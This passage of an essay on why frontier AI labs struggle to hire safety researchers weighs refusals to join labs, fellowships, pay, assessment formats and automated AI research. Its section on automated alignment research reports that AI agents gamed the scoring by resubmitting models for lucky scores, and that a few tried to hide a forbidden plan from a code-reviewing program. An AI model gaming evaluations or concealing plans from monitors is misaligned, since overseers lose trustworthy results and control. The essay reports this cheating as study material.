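Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, but he doubts it follows that any particular person should stay. In his view, resignations clearly raise public alarm, and a reasonable number of them might help both the push for a pause and the preparation for its failure. He also argues that those who remain need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

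Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that any company can believe it is the good one and must get ahead of the bad ones, and that if they all act on that belief, they create the race everyone says they fear. He would rather people act in ways that make the world better when their opponents act the same way. Alexander repeated in his reply, which Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one.

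Who is right depends largely on facts nobody knows yet. A strong safety team inside the leading lab would be enormously valuable if a few months of intensive work could make superintelligence safe. If that work would take decades, or the company would never use its lead to do it, the team would mostly make the race more respectable.

### Who takes the job instead

A simpler argument for joining is that somebody less worried will otherwise take the job. Halberstadt claims that plenty of extremely talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a refusal won't slow any lab down. The replacement would be just as capable but would focus on releasing the current model, whereas a worried researcher might choose problems that also matter for superintelligence. Employees also have more influence over the company than outsiders do, and if they resign, the public will pay more attention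 to them than to people who say they could have got the job. Halberstadt advises recruits to announce in advance what would make them leave, so their friends can hold them to it.

A commenter pointed out that this argument can lead to the opposite conclusion. If an equally good person would otherwise do the job, a worried researcher is free to work somewhere that only worried people will join, such as METR. Halberstadt agreed that anyone with a better safety job should keep it. The post was meant for people like its author, whose alternative is ordinary software engineering.

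To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a worried researcher at a lab would complete six projects a year that bear on superintelligence, and the person hired instead would complete two. By taking the job, the researcher adds four. On this count, the lab is a better choice than a software job at a bank. METR is slightly better than the lab if it would otherwise leave a post empty and the researcher could complete five such projects there. But if METR could hire someone else who would complete three, the researcher would add only two by going there, and the lab would be the better choice.

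This calculation leaves out any harm done by helping the lab. The same reasoning also seems to permit capabilities work, since somebody else would do that too, and Halberstadt admits to having no clear answer to this problem. Halberstadt tentatively suggests that capabilities research is obviously bad while prosaic alignment is a borderline case, so the fact that somebody else would do the work is enough to justify only prosaic alignment.

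A mass departure would create a different problem by removing mostly the people who worry about safety. One opponent of pressing researchers to quit guessed that this pressure would slow the field by 1% and reduce its awareness of the risks by 10%. Those numbers are only an illustration, but a lab with fewer dissenters could well become more reckless. But another participant argued that people can also oppose a company from outside, and that Kokotajlo achieved a lot by leaving.

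### Whether refusals make hiring harder

None of these resignations shows how many people decline to apply, and some are not cases of safety staff giving up on labs. Coxon built models on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), so his departure left a vacancy in capabilities work. Leike moved to a rival lab. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so their jobs became vacant without anyone refusing to do them.

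Many worried employees stay. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). They might leave after one more serious incident, or they may have decided that they can do more from inside. Coxon told Time that some colleagues had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

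Opinion among potential recruits may have moved further than opinion among staff. Alexander complains that newcomers to the AI safety community have never heard the case for his Plan C, and that older members scorn it. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes the community has reached a consensus in favour of SURA. Mowshowitz denies that there is a consensus for working only on a global pause. Neither has surveyed the community, and people who argue on forums may be unusually opposed to the labs. Still, Anthropic drew most of its early staff from this community, so it could lose some of the candidates it most wants to hire if the mood there changes.

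Even a small number of refusals could matter to a safety team. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people with the technical skills for a job, 100 are deeply worried about AI. Half of those 100 refuse to work at a lab, as do 5% of the other 900.

| Whom the lab will consider (illustrative numbers) | Qualified people | Refuse | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the skills | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |
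| Only people deeply worried about AI | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Refusals would halve the candidate pool of a lab that insists on mission alignment but have little effect on one that hires on skill alone. They are therefore more likely to explain a shortage of alignment researchers than a shortage of auditors or ordinary security engineers, who rarely come from the AI safety community.

The outside commenter who answered Halberstadt believes that some alignment jobs at top labs go unfilled, or go to noticeably less capable people, because too few applicants are good enough. The commenter based this partly on acquaintances in those jobs who seem unreliable or have long unproductive periods. This is very weak evidence, and a lack of strong applicants could mean either that the skills are rare or that people who have them are not applying.

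The labs could learn more from their own records by comparing the share of safety candidates who accepted offers before and after September 2026, doing the same for other jobs, and asking those who declined why. A fall among safety candidates alone would suggest that the resignations and Bengio's letter had an effect. Application numbers would be less informative, since a post with more than 115 million views might attract new people to safety work while putting off experienced ones. At Anthropic, the stock market listing in November would also complicate the comparison, because it changed what the company could offer when the moral argument was most prominent.

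METR's hiring problems are a reason to doubt that many highly skilled people refuse to join labs on principle. If many excellent researchers wanted to work on safety but not at a lab, METR should find them fairly easily. Some objectors may have gone into campaigning instead, and others may distrust an evaluator that depends on the labs for access to their models. But unless those groups are large, refusals probably worsen the shortage of safety researchers rather than being its main cause.

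## Which explanations the attempted remedies support

Labs and training organisations have tried several ways to fill safety jobs, and the four explanations predict different results. The explanations differ on whether able people are going unhired, whether higher pay brings more people into the field, whether candidates decline offers over trust or money, and whether AI systems will soon do the work that labs struggle to hire for.

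| Explanation | Able people outside safety jobs | Effect of higher pay | Main reason for declined offers | Effect of AI doing more research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few experienced people | Rare | Moves staff between employers | A rival safety job | Helps only if AI can also judge and supervise |
| Training for the wrong jobs | Common, but trained for research | Attracts engineers from other industries | Few suitable people get offers | Makes the surplus of junior researchers worse |
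| Stronger offers elsewhere | Common, in other employers' jobs | Fills vacancies quickly | Money, shares or more interesting work | Raises pay for people who can direct AI |
| Refusals and departures | Common, by choice | Changes little | Distrust of the labs | Lets labs manage with fewer objectors |

Critics who think employers search too narrowly would change the first row, because they expect other industries to have many able people. More than one explanation can be true of the same lab, so a remedy that supports one doesn't refute the others.

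### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic's Fellows Program has the most informative record. It began as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people over six months. According to a University of Chicago listing, Anthropic now runs several four-month cohorts a year and pays fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing power. USC Viterbi (2026) told its students that applicants for the January 2027 cohort needed strong Python skills, but no doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers.

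More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. An older version of the company's text, still on the website Gravityer, put the share at over 40% for the first cohort, so it may have fallen slightly as the programme grew. A cohort of 32 fellows, the size implied by the acceptance rate mentioned earlier, would give Anthropic 11 or 12 safety staff.

Some people without the usual credentials are evidently employable at a frontier lab after four months with a mentor, which a strict version of the scarcity argument wouldn't predict. But Anthropic picks its fellows from a huge number of applicants, and might have hired some of the fellows without the program. It would help to know what happened to the strongest applicants it rejected. If rival labs hired many of them within two years, Anthropic is overlooking able people. If almost none found research work, they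 may not have been good enough, or every employer may be overlooking the same people.

OpenAI's equivalent is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it has no hiring results yet. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset. Fellows get credits for the company's models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. They will therefore finish with little practice in the production work that implementation roles require.

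Google DeepMind researchers supervise newcomers through MATS, alongside mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, and MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month and covered housing, meals and travel. There seems to be no published figure for how many of these fellows Google DeepMind hires.

### Recruiting people with long careers

Anthropic has recently started looking for much more senior outsiders. Its Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. They don't need a background in machine learning. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, the same range it has advertised for permanent alignment researchers. They get a mentor, computing power and time set aside for study.

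Anthropic's reasoning is close to the critics'. It believes that as models improve, AI research depends more and more on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often already do this well. If that is right, research taste is less scarce than it looks, because a good physicist can bring it from physics and learn machine learning later. By the scarcity argument, though, the physicist's judgment should transfer poorly, because they haven't spent years seeing which AI experiments turn out to matter.

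Applications closed on 22 November 2026, so it is too early to say who is right. After six months, Anthropic could find out by asking researchers to rate project plans from the residents and from people who have spent several years in AI safety, without telling them who wrote each plan.

In a related programme, Anthropic hires specialists in law, policy, philosophy, economics and cognitive science as *Conceptual Reasoning Fellows*, paying them $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Much of their work is turning their knowledge into tests and training environments for Claude. This could ease a shortage of legal or policy experts without requiring anyone to change career. However, some of the work is capabilities work, and experts willing to come for four months may not want a permanent job.

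Transfers from other engineering teams are probably the most widely used remedy. MATS Research found that labs rely heavily on them for implementation roles. If the transferred engineers do well, years of AI safety experience can't be essential for those roles. Transfers also avoid the problem of candidates who distrust the lab, since an engineer who already works there has accepted it as an employer. But labs haven't published how many vacancies they fill this way, how long transferred engineers take to become useful, or how many return to their old teams. Without those figures, we can't tell whether labs rely on transfers because insiders are good at the job or because they are easier to assess.

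New programmes for security and government work test more directly whether training prepares people for the wrong jobs. cleverhack lists two that began at the Generator Residency. M3 is a fellowship that pays experienced security specialists to take part, and the Longitude DC Intensive is for technical people moving into policy. The research institute GovAI is also offering a track in London for professionals in communications, policy, operations and programme management.

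If a lack of suitable training is the problem, graduates of M3 should find jobs at labs quickly. If better offers elsewhere are the problem, few senior security staff will apply to the fellowship, or those who do will return to their old employers afterwards. MATS Research's interviewees recommended placements in government, but the results of these are harder to interpret because someone who learns how an agency works may decide to stay there. That would be a success for the field but wouldn't fill a lab's vacancy.

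For all these programmes, the most useful figures would be how many qualified people applied, how many got offers from labs, and how long labs took to fill comparable jobs before and after the programme. Time to hire is especially informative for security roles, where a few dozen extra candidates could noticeably shorten it.

### Four weeks or many months

Employers told MATS Research that they wanted to assess candidates for longer, but some also proposed work trials of only four weeks. The two proposals fit different beliefs about how common able people are.

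The advocates of short trials thought they could assess four to five times as many candidates but would get less research done. In an invented example, a group of employers can run either 100 long assessments a year, which judge 90% of candidates correctly, or 450 short trials, which judge 75% correctly.

| Candidates who are able (illustrative) | Format | Able people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass |
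|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 long assessments | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 450 short trials | 34 | 101 |
| 50% | 100 long assessments | 45 | 5 |
| 50% | 450 short trials | 169 | 56 |

Short trials find nearly four times as many able people as long assessments do, whether 10% or half of candidates are able. But three-quarters of those who pass a short trial are unsuitable if only 10% of candidates are able, compared with a quarter if half are, and the employer still has to find out which ones. An employer who believes the scarcity argument should therefore prefer long assessments, while one who thinks many good people go unhired should prefer short trials. An employer could also run the short trial first and give a longer assessment only to those who pass.

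Both formats are hard on people with jobs. A student can easily take four weeks for a trial, but a security manager with a mortgage may have to resign or use up a year's holiday. So an employer that finds mostly junior candidates through short trials shouldn't conclude that senior candidates are rare.

MATS has moved towards the longer format. Its residency lasts 6 to 24 months and pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to work largely independently. It accepts up to 30 people a year, according to cleverhack, far fewer than the 2,000 or more research fellows expected in 2026. Still, two years of independent work should show much more about someone's research taste than a three-month project.

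A cheaper proposal from the interviews is a standard form on which mentors rate each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, which would give newcomers something better than an ordinary reference. To judge whether the form works and which length of trial is best, employers would need to know how well each assessment predicts performance a year or two after hiring. They could collect that information fairly easily, but a single organisation may hire too few people to learn much from its own records.

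### Pay, trust and declined offers

The fellowships are a rough test of whether higher pay attracts more newcomers. Anthropic's weekly stipend is more than three times that of MATS, yet each programme received a little over 2,000 applications in the rounds with known figures. The comparison is imperfect because MATS also covers housing and has been running for longer, but its lower stipend doesn't seem to leave it short of applicants.

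Experienced people may respond differently. METR's large pay rises haven't filled its vacancies, which fits the view that suitable people are rare, though METR can't match the equity that labs offer. The Anthropic Residency is a better test of how outsiders respond, because many professors could try AI safety without taking a pay cut. To show that higher pay enlarges the field, an employer would have to record where each recruit worked before.

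There is almost no data on declined offers, but two figures about Anthropic's fellows allow a guess. According to Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time job offers. If no more than half of all fellows got an offer, and more than 35% of all fellows joined, they accepted at least 70% of the offers. The calculation is fragile because the first figure comes from a site that lists opportunities for young people, and the two figures may cover different cohorts. Taken at face value, it suggests that few fellows turn down a job at Anthropic after working with the company for four months. Most people who distrust the company would not have applied for the fellowship, so the figures don't include them.

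The effects of trust and money are easier to separate when two employers pay the same. Like Anthropic's fellows, OpenAI's receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. But when OpenAI started recruiting, its reputation was under more strain than Anthropic's. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the company announced the program on 6 April 2026, hours after The New Yorker reported that it had dissolved its superalignment team and another team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence. If people offered both fellowships mostly chose Anthropic's, money would be an unlikely reason. Plausible reasons would include trust and Anthropic's longer record of hiring its fellows.

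If labs ask people why they declined a permanent job, an independent interviewer would probably get more candid answers, because it is less awkward to tell a recruiter that the salary was too low than that the company is endangering the world. A lab could also try improving its offer, since a candidate who still refuses at twice the salary was probably not holding out for more money.

### AI agents as safety researchers

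All these remedies assume that labs need more people. The alternative is to have AI do the work, which Anthropic researchers have tested on problems where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers" to pursue them. They think a shortage of people limits progress in alignment, at least for carrying out existing ideas.

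In one experiment, AI agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Nine agents, working in parallel for a total of 800 hours, reached 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour, according to Anthropic.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained a small open model for about half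 an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent tried again.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model started at 40% on a benchmark (a standard test) and reached 70%, it had closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting a difficult test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

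The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

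This contest was uneven because the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that had received a score. Chen and colleagues accept that picking the best of so many noisy results overstates the agents' performance, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier labs might have had better ideas. But price matters too, and eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the chips, and produced far more than one idea.

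Another part of the experiment casts more doubt on the belief that research taste will stay scarce. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems, at least, starting from an experienced researcher's idea had no measurable benefit.

People had still decided which failures to study and which benchmarks to use. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when the agents worked on a single one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Someone also had to design the checks against cheating, which the researchers found in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code.

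The method may also help with much stronger models. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioural test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If this result holds for a wider range of failures, labs will need fewer people to run such experiments.

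### Judging research

AI does worse on tasks where nobody can calculate a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to those where the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

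The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error for each model is around ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than guessing. When the two proposals in a pair addressed different questions, it agreed with the experts 69% of the time.

This kind of judgment doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at other things. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the differences between models could be noise.

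The human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after they talked and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident answers. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. If experienced researchers differ this much before discussion, a lab that rejects an applicant for poor research taste may sometimes be rejecting someone who merely disagrees with the interviewer. Having a second interviewer and letting the two discuss the applicant would be an easy way to reduce that risk.

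AI's research taste also looked weak in a much larger test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought those proposals trailed the human ones most in their chance of success.

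This is compatible with the agents' success in August, because those agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. A model whose first idea is mediocre can still do excellent research if a test shows within an hour that the idea failed. It has no such test for deciding whether a risk nobody has observed is worth two years of a team's work.

The skills most likely to stay scarce are therefore choosing which problems matter, designing tests that capture them, and noticing when a good score is misleading. The ability to run experiments on a well-understood failure should become much less scarce. That is bad news for fellows who have mainly learned this skill, and it fits MATS Research's forecast that employers will want fewer Iterators and more Connectors. None of these experiments covers protecting model weights, writing a weapons policy or persuading a legislator, so they give no reason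 to expect those shortages to ease.

AI could even make experienced people harder to find, because somebody has to check what it produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and its hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. A supervisor of three juniors may now have to keep up with all their agents as well.

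AI models are not yet close to fully replacing staff at the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the group, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Wilmers and colleagues' findings cover Anthropic as a whole. Separate figures for its safety teams would show whether AI is easing their shortage or shifting it to a different skill. If vacancies for people who run experiments fill faster while those for research leads stay open longer, AI is replacing the plentiful skill and increasing demand for the rare one. It would also help to compare AI agents with researchers who have as long as the agents do to see their results and revise their ideas.
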